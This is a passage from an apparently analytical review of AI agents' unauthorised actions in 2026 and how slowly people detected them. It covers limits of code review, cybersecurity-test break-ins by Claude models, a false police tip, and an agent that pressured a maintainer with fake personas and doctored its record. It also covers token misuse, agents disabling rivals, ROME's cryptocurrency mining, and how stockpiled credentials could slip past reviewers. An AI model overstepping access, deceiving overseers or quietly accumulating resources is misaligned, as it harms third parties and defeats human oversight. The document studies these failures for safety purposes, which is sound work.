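| 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
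| 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 68% | 21% | 86% |

The last row combines the share of changes that humans reviewed at the company He and colleagues studied with the detection rate for the MD5 flaw under ordinary instructions. These numbers come from different settings, so 86% is an illustration, not an estimate for that company. In the first row, reading every remaining change would raise the share of problems caught by only ten percentage points, because readers would still miss half the problems in what they read.

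The calculation assumes that flaws are equally common in changes that people read and changes they don't. That may be roughly true of honest mistakes, but probably not of sabotage.

How much an AI reviewer helps depends on how much its misses overlap with those of human reviewers. Suppose it examines every change and catches 70% of flaws. If its misses are independent of the human misses, it catches 70% of the 60% of flaws that people miss, and 18% of all flaws escape. If it catches everything that people catch plus some more, 30% escape.

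No company can observe these escape rates directly, so managers use substitutes such as the revert rate, the share of changes that undo an earlier change. At the company with the doubled output, the revert rate declined slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes than new features in the week or two after an AI-written change, and found no meaningful difference. They treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects and incidents.

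A steady revert rate can't rule out undiscovered flaws, because a change is reverted only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. A hidden vulnerability causes no noticeable problem until an attacker or a researcher finds it. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 changes visibly break something and developers revert them all, while another 100 contain a hidden vulnerability. If the number with a hidden vulnerability doubles, the revert rate is still 2%. Less scrutiny could even lower the rate, because people would find fewer changes to undo.

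Random checks are better evidence, but a clean result doesn't rule out a low rate of flaws. If 300 independent and reliable checks find no flaw, the true rate may still be about 1%. At that rate, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing, so the chance that all 300 find nothing is 0.99^300, or about 5%. In general, after *n* clean checks, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that fewer than one change in 10,000 contains a flaw would therefore take about 30,000 clean checks.

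If each check catches only half the flaws, 300 clean checks are still consistent with a true flaw rate of about 2%. It is also hard to make the checks independent when agents copy from the same examples and the same model does all the checking. If that model always misses a certain kind of flaw, 300 clean reviews provide no evidence about that kind.

### Why no perfect checker exists

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This result, known as Rice's theorem, rules out a program that could always correctly predict what any other program would do. Such a program would make sampling unnecessary.

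Suppose a perfect checker could report whether any given program will ever delete a file. For any program P, we could write a wrapper that simulates P without letting it touch real files, then deletes a file once the simulation finishes. The wrapper deletes a file if and only if P eventually stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

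The theorem applies to a single procedure that must answer correctly for every possible program. People can still prove things about particular programs, many of which are simple enough. For example, if an archive importer checks each final path before writing and refuses any outside its folder, someone can prove that it never writes outside that folder. An automatic checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know", or by accepting only programs written in a restricted style that is easy to analyse. Formal proofs are practical for some software, but each covers only the property that somebody thought to state.

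### Should agents replace human reviewers?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. In his account, reviewers approve an agent's code because it looks right and passes the tests, and because proper scrutiny would take too much effort. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and approvals involve less real scrutiny. He proposes that independent agents review most changes, and that people step in when an agent reports uncertainty or when a change is high-risk, architecturally new or subject to regulation.

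The evidence on human review supports much of his diagnosis. The silent approvals at the company whose output doubled look much like the rubber stamps he describes, and one in five is a poor detection rate for a password flaw that one participant called very obvious. His claim that agents can already do the job at least as well is less well supported. Yang and colleagues, using newer measurements, conclude that agents should work without human supervision only on narrow changes where a mistake would matter little.

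The main objection is that the models that write and review the code may have the same blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) develops this argument with small experiments, each using five functions with one planted bug apiece. Some bugs were textbook mistakes. Others were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. For example, one program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, though either should have been enough. Across reviewers from three model families, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the bug relied on knowledge from outside the code.

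Monperrus accepts that models can share blind spots, and recommends using several reviewers based on different models, along with specialised models for security. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested part of this idea on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. One review by the model that wrote the work plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writer model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than diversity. The study is small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

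Song also cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

Models recognise most of their own vulnerable code when asked to review it, so an AI reviewer doesn't share all of the coding model's blind spots. A second AI reviewer should help most with this kind of carelessness. It can't help much when it lacks a necessary fact, such as which files the LocalAI function was allowed to read. A maintainer who knows the rule could catch the flaw, or write the rule down so that an AI reviewer can apply it.

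This also exposes a weakness in how Monperrus divides the work. Like Yang and colleagues, he thinks people should keep reviewing consequential changes, but somebody has to recognise which ones are consequential. A function that fetches a file from a URL looks routine, and an agent that doesn't see the danger won't report any uncertainty about it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would keep people responsible without requiring them to read every line. Independent auditors inside an AI company would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without alerting the team responsible. They would then call the team to a meeting at short notice. The team would have to explain the design, how the implementation behaves, what can fail and why they made their choices, without getting answers from an AI. For each important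 aspect, at least one person would have to show adequate understanding. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team had caught up.

A small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If teams would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If teams would fail only 5%, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. Audits are therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one bad change among thousands.

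Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the audits, and they acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. A team could also understand its work and still miss what is wrong with it. For example, it could explain correctly how its URL function works and why it built it that way, but never think of an address that begins with `file://`.

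## What have agents done in real systems, and how long did it go unnoticed?

In the best-documented cases from 2026, the people running an AI agent took between a few days and about seven months to learn that it had acted on other people's systems without permission. The time between an agent's action and its discovery by someone responsible is called the detection lag. The longest lags ended only because a company searched its old logs.

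### Four tests that reached real companies

Four of the cases come from cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran on its Claude models. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. According to the instructions, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew about the misconfiguration.

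Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a made-up company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported in its follow-up assessment of September 9 that the agent had also deleted records. In another test, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

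In the third case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the agent used one of them to get into a security company's live database. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its own review.

Anthropic began the review on July 23 because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That intrusion lasted five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic found all three incidents in its own tests on July 24 and notified the affected organisations on July 27. The earliest activity dated from April. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

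### How much searching it took

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs with possible internet access, and the agent overlooked a set that included this one. The company came across the set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

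Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job) and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that had signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

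People could not have done the second pass. Even at five minutes per transcript, one person working full time would need almost 400 years to read all 9.2 million, and the agents in the four incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run.

The wider search fixed the gap in coverage, but its result still depends on how well a model judges what it reads. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. These missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. The wider search caught that case, but nobody can check whether it was misled in the same way on incidents that are still unknown.

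A search for severe incidents can also miss milder ones. Anthropic reported the result of the wider search on September 9, and on September 28 it found another unauthorised action, which had taken place in July.

### A false tip in a murder case

In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, filled in the tip form and submitted it. The tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description.

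Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The omission is easy to understand because most web forms, such as newsletter sign-ups, are harmless, but submitting this one sent the police a false report.

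Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on October 7. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then, and that they found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept the tip from wasting investigators' time, but it probably also delayed the discovery, because a detective who followed up might have found that no witness existed.

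Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude ran commands on outside servers, accessed data that required a fee or bypassed limits on its web tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. That judgment seems fair for the tip, but mostly because of the filter. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

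### An attack on an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident much sooner. It had given seven models a capture-the-flag challenge, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5.

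In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change. When somebody publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, reports no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents.

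The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. The activity was caught within at most three days partly because of luck. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, so the alarm came from general network monitoring, and an agent that attracted less attention on the network might have continued for longer. UK AISI found no evidence that the activity caused real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

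| Case | Action | Discovery | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) breaks into third parties | January 2026 | August 2026, while Anthropic gathered files for METR | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the three incidents reported in July | April 2026 | July 24, in Anthropic's review | About 3 months |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28, in Anthropic's test logs | 72 days |
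| Mythos 5 targets an open-source project | July 25–28, 2026 | July 28, by UK AISI's security team | Up to 3 days |

All of these agents were under test, but a well-known case from July 2025 involved a commercial product. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X at the time that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to change nothing without permission. By his account, the agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

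Lemkin didn't have to search logs to find the damage, because he was working with the agent himself and the entire database he used was gone. In Anthropic's tests, the owners of the damaged systems didn't know that an agent was involved, and the people with the agent's logs weren't looking at those systems.

### From "operational failure" to recklessness

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs an agent). The models had been wrongly told that they were offline, and in their written reasoning they regularly called the internet a simulation. Six weeks later the company withdrew this interpretation, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

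Anthropic now diagnoses two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify its actions. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Most of the evidence comes from the 1,881 actions that Mythos 5 took in the PyPI case.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from that run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions, called it simulated for 72%, and ignored the question for the rest.

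This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question and nobody had asked the original model anything. The original had also read instructions saying that it was offline, which gave it a legitimate reason to doubt signs of a live network. But that doubt should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, and instead it grew. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online around action 1,400.

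A second experiment tested whether the model's stated belief was driving its behaviour. Just before the model committed to its plan, researchers inserted signs that the network was real, then let the model continue. It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still went ahead with the attack about 45% of the time, the same as before. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the network wasn't real, correcting that belief should have made attacks less frequent.

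When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It therefore seems to have acted recklessly, going ahead whenever it was not certain that the host was live.

Reminders also became less effective as the model kept working. When a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. That fell to 55% after one turn of its own work and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A rule written at the top of a task that runs for hours may therefore lose much of its effect.

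The other models failed somewhat differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the right name. The model was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

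Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reached a similar diagnosis for the UK case. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the situation. When asked, it usually answered after about four additions that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

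Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people, although the size of the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question. A model's answer to a safety question is therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a long task. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test.

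The main weakness of all these follow-up experiments is that they took place in simulations. A model that called its surroundings simulated was correct, and its behaviour there may not carry over to the real internet. Both organisations also investigated incidents in their own tests and shared their findings with each other. METR is to review the incidents independently.

An agent can have either fault without a hidden purpose. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal beyond completing the exercise, and found no single cause of their behavior in their training. A reckless agent is most likely to cause harm when its task is hard or impossible to complete by permitted means. In some of the UK runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs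 where they had everything they needed.

### Why the effects arrive late

An agent's log ends when its task ends, but several common kinds of action keep having effects afterwards.

A published package runs on other people's machines whenever they choose to install it, but the log may record only a successful upload. Removing the package from the registry prevents new installations but doesn't remove it from machines that already have it. If the maintainer in the UK case had accepted the malicious change, users would have received it as they updated, possibly over months.

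Scheduled jobs, which run a program at set times, delay effects even on the operator's own machines. Suppose an agent tidying a server adds a nightly job that deletes files more than 90 days old, and the oldest file is 30 days old. A reviewer who checks the next morning will find every file in place. The first deletion comes 60 days later, long after the task has closed, and looks like routine maintenance because the server itself carries it out.

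An altered record can stay unnoticed until somebody needs it. If one customer among thousands is deleted, nobody may notice until that customer calls. By then the damage may be permanent, because many organisations keep backups only for a limited time. With 30 days of backups and a 72-day lag like that of the police tip, every surviving copy would contain the error.

Once an agent sends a message to a third party, the operator can't reliably take it back, and the recipient can act on it, forward it or file it. Messages can also reach other agents. In the UK test, one agent left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. A reviewer who read each run separately could easily have missed that one agent was building on another's unauthorised work. UK AISI had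 to work with GitHub to remove what was left and notify the people involved.

In all four situations, the operator has the log but doesn't see the effect. At most, the affected person sees it, without access to the log. PyPI removed a malicious package and the police had a spam entry, but neither had reason to suspect a test at an AI company. Monitoring actions as they happen can shorten the delay in noticing, and both Anthropic and UK AISI have since introduced it for their tests.

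### Why these cases don't give a base rate

In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, had reached real organisations' systems without authorisation. In the UK test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The second rate is roughly 5,000 times the first, but comparing them this way may be misleading.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Anthropic's total covers many models and every run the search flagged as possibly having internet access, but counts only break-ins. The UK figure covers one model on one very hard challenge with internet access, and counts any action outside the permitted scope. In both cases, the agents had instructions to attack something and the usual misuse safeguards were off. UK AISI says it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

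The runs aren't independent either. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same test and the same victim, because the same coincidence of names misled the agent each time. Some of the UK agents used what earlier agents had left behind. Ten bad runs can therefore provide much less information than ten separate events.

Nobody has a reliable count of incidents in ordinary commercial use from which to calculate a rate. An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, traces it to an agent and decides to disclose it. Anthropic's first three incidents surfaced in a search prompted by another company's disclosure, and the count rose to four because Anthropic happened to look at a missing set of files. A company that keeps no transcripts, or never searches them, will report no incidents, so ranking companies by their disclosures would penalise those that searched most thoroughly.

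The known lags are also biased towards short ones, because an incident can't be recorded until someone discovers it. A table drawn up in December 2026 can include incidents that took three days to find from almost any month of the year, but incidents that took seven months to find only if they happened by early May. Recent months will therefore look safer than they were, especially for the slow harms that are hardest to reverse.

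## Do agents acquire access, computing power or money their tasks do not need?

AI agents have repeatedly taken access that nobody gave them, but in most documented cases they used it to finish their task. The clearest reported exception is ROME, a model that mined cryptocurrency on the servers training it. It is much harder to tell whether agents build up resources for later, because an agent that keeps something without using it leaves little to notice.

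### Why almost any goal could favour more resources

This worry predates today's agents. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. More computing power would let it search more moves, money would buy more computing power, and being switched off would stop it from winning. He argued that without special precautions such a robot would try to acquire resources, copy itself onto other machines and resist being turned off. Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including resources and self-preservation.

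An agent that has a reason to acquire extra resources may still not do so, because acquiring them takes effort and getting caught may end its chance of reaching the goal. Some goals also need very little. For example, an agent that has to rename a file has no use for a second server. The argument is therefore strongest for open-ended goals that an agent pursues over a long time.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

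Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The agent's power in a state is roughly the most reward it could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions.

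Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a hallway, from which the agent can go to B, C or D and stay there. Give each outcome a random reward between 0 and 1. The average reward at A is 1/2. From the hallway the agent can pick the best of three outcomes, which averages 3/4, so it has more power there. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, it should go left only when A is the best of the four. A is best for 25% of reward functions, so going right is optimal for the other 75%. With 99 outcomes behind the right door, going right would be optimal for 99%.

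The result doesn't depend on how the rewards are drawn. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of those the best reward is behind the right-hand door. When Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favour power, they mean that, for any reward function, at least half of the versions made by shuffling its rewards among the states favour power, leaving ties aside.

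The theorems apply only to environments with a certain symmetry, where the options left by one choice match some of the options left by a choice that leaves more. Shutdown often fits this description, because a shut-down agent stays in one state while a running agent can still reach many. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally.

### Why trained agents may behave differently

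But developers don't choose an agent's goal at random. They reward specific things, such as fixing a bug, and those rewards may well be among the minority that favour the left door. If A means "the job is done and the agent has stopped", a sensible developer will make A the best outcome every time. The share of possible reward functions that favour power is therefore not the probability that training will produce an agent that seeks power.

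Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks are only partly observable, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later dropped the assumption of optimality and proved similar results for any decision procedure that a change of parameters can redirect towards enough different outcomes. These results do not establish which parameters training selects. Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argued that training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and doesn't by default produce an agent that wants reward.

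In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned the thesis even for ideally rational agents. He considered such agents with random desires and found a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. The two are easy to confuse because people often call both "power".

These arguments are a reason to look for resource acquisition, but they can't be used to predict how common it is. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two ways a model could learn to acquire resources during training. Its training tasks could accidentally reward harmful power-seeking directly. Or training that rewards long-range planning could generalise into power-seeking, even if every outcome it rewarded was benign.

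### Tokens that belonged to someone else

The best-documented cases in ordinary work come from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. They involve authentication tokens, strings of characters that a program sends to an online service instead of a password.

In one case described by Anthropic, a user asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced token that it knew belonged to a different user, and used that. In the other case, the model needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running, and used its user's account to ask a chatbot a question in a public channel. Anthropic notes that it had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer.

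Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) calls this behaviour "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens". It concludes that the simple goal of completing assigned tasks explains such lapses well, and that they don't suggest a more specific dangerous goal. That fits both cases, since each token solved an immediate problem. But needing some kind of access didn't entitle the model to use the tokens it found, and it could have asked its user to log in or to provide a search tool.

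There is also a selection effect, because people noticed these tokens when the model used them. If it had copied a third token and never used it, there would have been no odd pull request or chat message to report. In addition to staff reports, Anthropic used an AI monitor to check about 10% of the model's actions in its coding tool. The monitor found occasional similar incidents, including cases where the model used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Anthropic gives no rate for these incidents.

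Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a rate for a wider category, attempts to get around restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal. Mythos 5 made such attempts in less than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. But an agent can produce hundreds of responses in one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% per response and incidents were independent, about 2% of tasks with 200 responses would include at least one. The true figure could be much lower, particularly if incidents cluster in a few tasks.

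Taking access to finish a task can still be dangerous. In the April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered it somewhat plausible that the model would launch an unmonitored copy of itself just to get around permissions or usage limits. The company had no evidence that the model would use such a copy for anything worse. In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

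### Checking the training tasks for incentives

Anthropic also looked for the causes of power-seeking by examining the environments used for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Anthropic calls this a power-seeking evaluation, although it doesn't test how a model behaves.

An early version of Mythos Preview audited each environment using information about how it worked. It had to assess whether the environment encouraged a model to optimise for goals that extend broadly into the real world, and whether power, resources or influence would help the model get a high score. It was instructed to judge each environment by whether a strategy that worked there would be worrying if the trained model used it elsewhere, and not to dismiss an environment because it was a simulation.

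The model rated each environment from 0 to 100, and none scored above 18. The audit repeatedly failed to run on 0.3% of environments, which staff checked by hand. They also reviewed every environment that scored above 5 and found nothing concerning.

This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic wasn't openly rewarding its models for gaining resources. It would be stronger if the auditor had also rated environments deliberately built to reward hoarding, since it is hard to know what 18 means without those scores for comparison. The auditor was also rating tasks that Anthropic uses to train models like itself. However, the February report describes an earlier audit by a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, which also gave no environment more than 18. The maximums could match because the tasks changed little or because the models use the scale in similar ways.

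Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on a repeat of the audit in August, objects that the audit assumes models will do each task as intended. A task can look harmless but be impossible to complete as written, or contain a shortcut that its designers missed. A model might then learn to search for extra access because nothing else works. Anthropic's monitoring found some behaviour of this kind during training, when Mythos Preview escalated its access within the training environment after something blocked it.

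### Agents that stopped their rivals

An agent can also gain resources by taking them from other agents. The system card reports a case in which Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems. The software sometimes started several of them in the same directory by mistake, with shared files and a shared limit on how often they could call a service. Many agents shut down the others' processes and tried to protect their own. Some disguised their processes' names or launched decoys.

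This resembles Omohundro's chess robot on a small scale. An agent that only has to solve a mathematics problem still has a reason to avoid shutdown and to want a larger share of a limited service. But the agents were reacting to an immediate obstacle, and Anthropic doesn't report that they went on to acquire capacity beyond the directory they shared.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 13, 2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour of this kind. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine. Each had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

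With all the models, agents quickly came to treat the others' interference as deliberate. Agents wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and some locked the others' accounts or removed their administrator rights. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those one agent had first locked out the others and later restored their access.

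The agents were competing for something they needed, because their instructions were incompatible and only one version of the program could stay in place. The experiment therefore measures how far agents will go to keep a contested resource, not whether they seek resources in general. Locking a rival's account goes further than the task requires, though, because it also stops the rival from doing any other work on that machine.

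Another of these experiments measured demand for a shared resource more directly. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to ask more often than its rivals, which was enough to clog the system even if none of them wanted to stockpile capacity.

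### The model that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a security incident during the training of ROME, an agent model that learned to write code and run commands through reinforcement learning. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The flagged activity included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which is harder to explain as an attempt to finish the task.

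The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. The agent had diverted processors from training to mining, and had once opened a hidden connection from a server to an outside address. The prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

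The detection is fairly convincing because two independent records agree. However, the account omits the number of episodes, the amount of computing time or money involved, and who would have received the coins. It also omits the full commands, which would help to rule out other explanations. For example, the agent might have installed an infected package that produced the mining traffic.

The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but it is unclear what goal the mining served. ROME's coding tasks were scored by tests, and mining doesn't help code pass a test. If anything, it used up computing power the agent could have used for the task. So ROME is a poor fit for the usual argument that agents acquire resources to serve their goals. The agent may have been trying out commands from its training data, or it may have had a goal beyond the task, but the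 published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

ROME also shows a limit of auditing training tasks. If an auditor scored coding tasks by whether extra resources would help a model pass the tests, most would probably score low, yet the mining happened during training on tasks like these.

### Need, surplus and accumulation

An agent may take only what its task needs, take more because it is convenient, or accumulate something for later use, and all three can look the same in a log. Suppose an agent has to read one table in a database and obtains a credential (a token, password or key that grants access). If the credential opens only that table, the agent has taken what it needs. If it opens the whole database because that was quicker to arrange, the agent has more access than it needs. If the agent saves the credential so that it can get in next month, it is accumulating access.

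An experimenter could tell these apart by changing the situation and watching what the agent does:

| Kind of acquisition | Agent can't have the resource | A smaller grant is just as easy to get | Agent believes no tasks will follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Task fails | Takes the smaller grant | Still takes it |
| Convenient surplus | Task succeeds, perhaps more slowly | Usually takes the smaller grant | Still takes it |
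| Accumulation | Task succeeds | Prefers the larger grant | Takes less or nothing |

The last column is the most informative, because only accumulation depends on there being future tasks. It is also the hardest to test, since the agent has to believe what it is told about them. An agent that saves credentials out of habit, without any plan, would keep saving them even when no tasks will follow, so it would look like an agent taking a surplus although it would still end up with a stockpile.

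During one test, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files it was supposed to change. According to the system card, it added a script to a system file. The script would give the model access to the task's directory and then delete itself. The model labelled the script clearly and described it in its final message, although self-deleting code looks like an attempt to hide something. The intervention was unauthorised, but the script was limited to what the task needed.

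By these standards, the Opus 4.6 tokens were needed but not permitted, and its overly broad permissions were probably more than its task needed. ROME's mining looks most like accumulation, because its task didn't need the mining and money is useful mainly later or elsewhere. This interpretation would be much more convincing with evidence that the agent had kept the proceeds or tried to spend them.

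### One unneeded credential from each of 200 tasks

Small acquisitions are hard to spot individually because each has a plausible excuse. Suppose a company's agent does one maintenance task a day for 200 days. Each task needs three credentials, but the agent obtains four and copies the fourth into a notes file that it can read in later sessions.

A person reviewing a single task sees one extra credential, perhaps for a server whose logs might have been useful if the repair had failed. Keeping the credential creates no further activity, so the only sign is that the agent never deleted it. Reviewers rarely look for actions an agent didn't take.

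If reviewers have a 2% chance of questioning each of the 200 extra credentials, the chance that they question none is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. On average they would question about four, and if they treat each as an isolated slip and cancel it, the agent keeps the other 196. If the chance of a question is only 0.1%, there is an 82% chance that they question none. The 1.8% and 82% figures assume that reviewers judge independently. If the same excuse satisfies all of them, the credentials are more likely to go unquestioned.

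The collection can also be dangerous when no single credential is. Suppose five of the credentials let the holder submit a payment and five others let the holder approve one. A reviewer would be right to call each one harmless, because none of the ten can move money alone. But the agent can move money by pairing one credential of each kind, and there are 25 such pairs.

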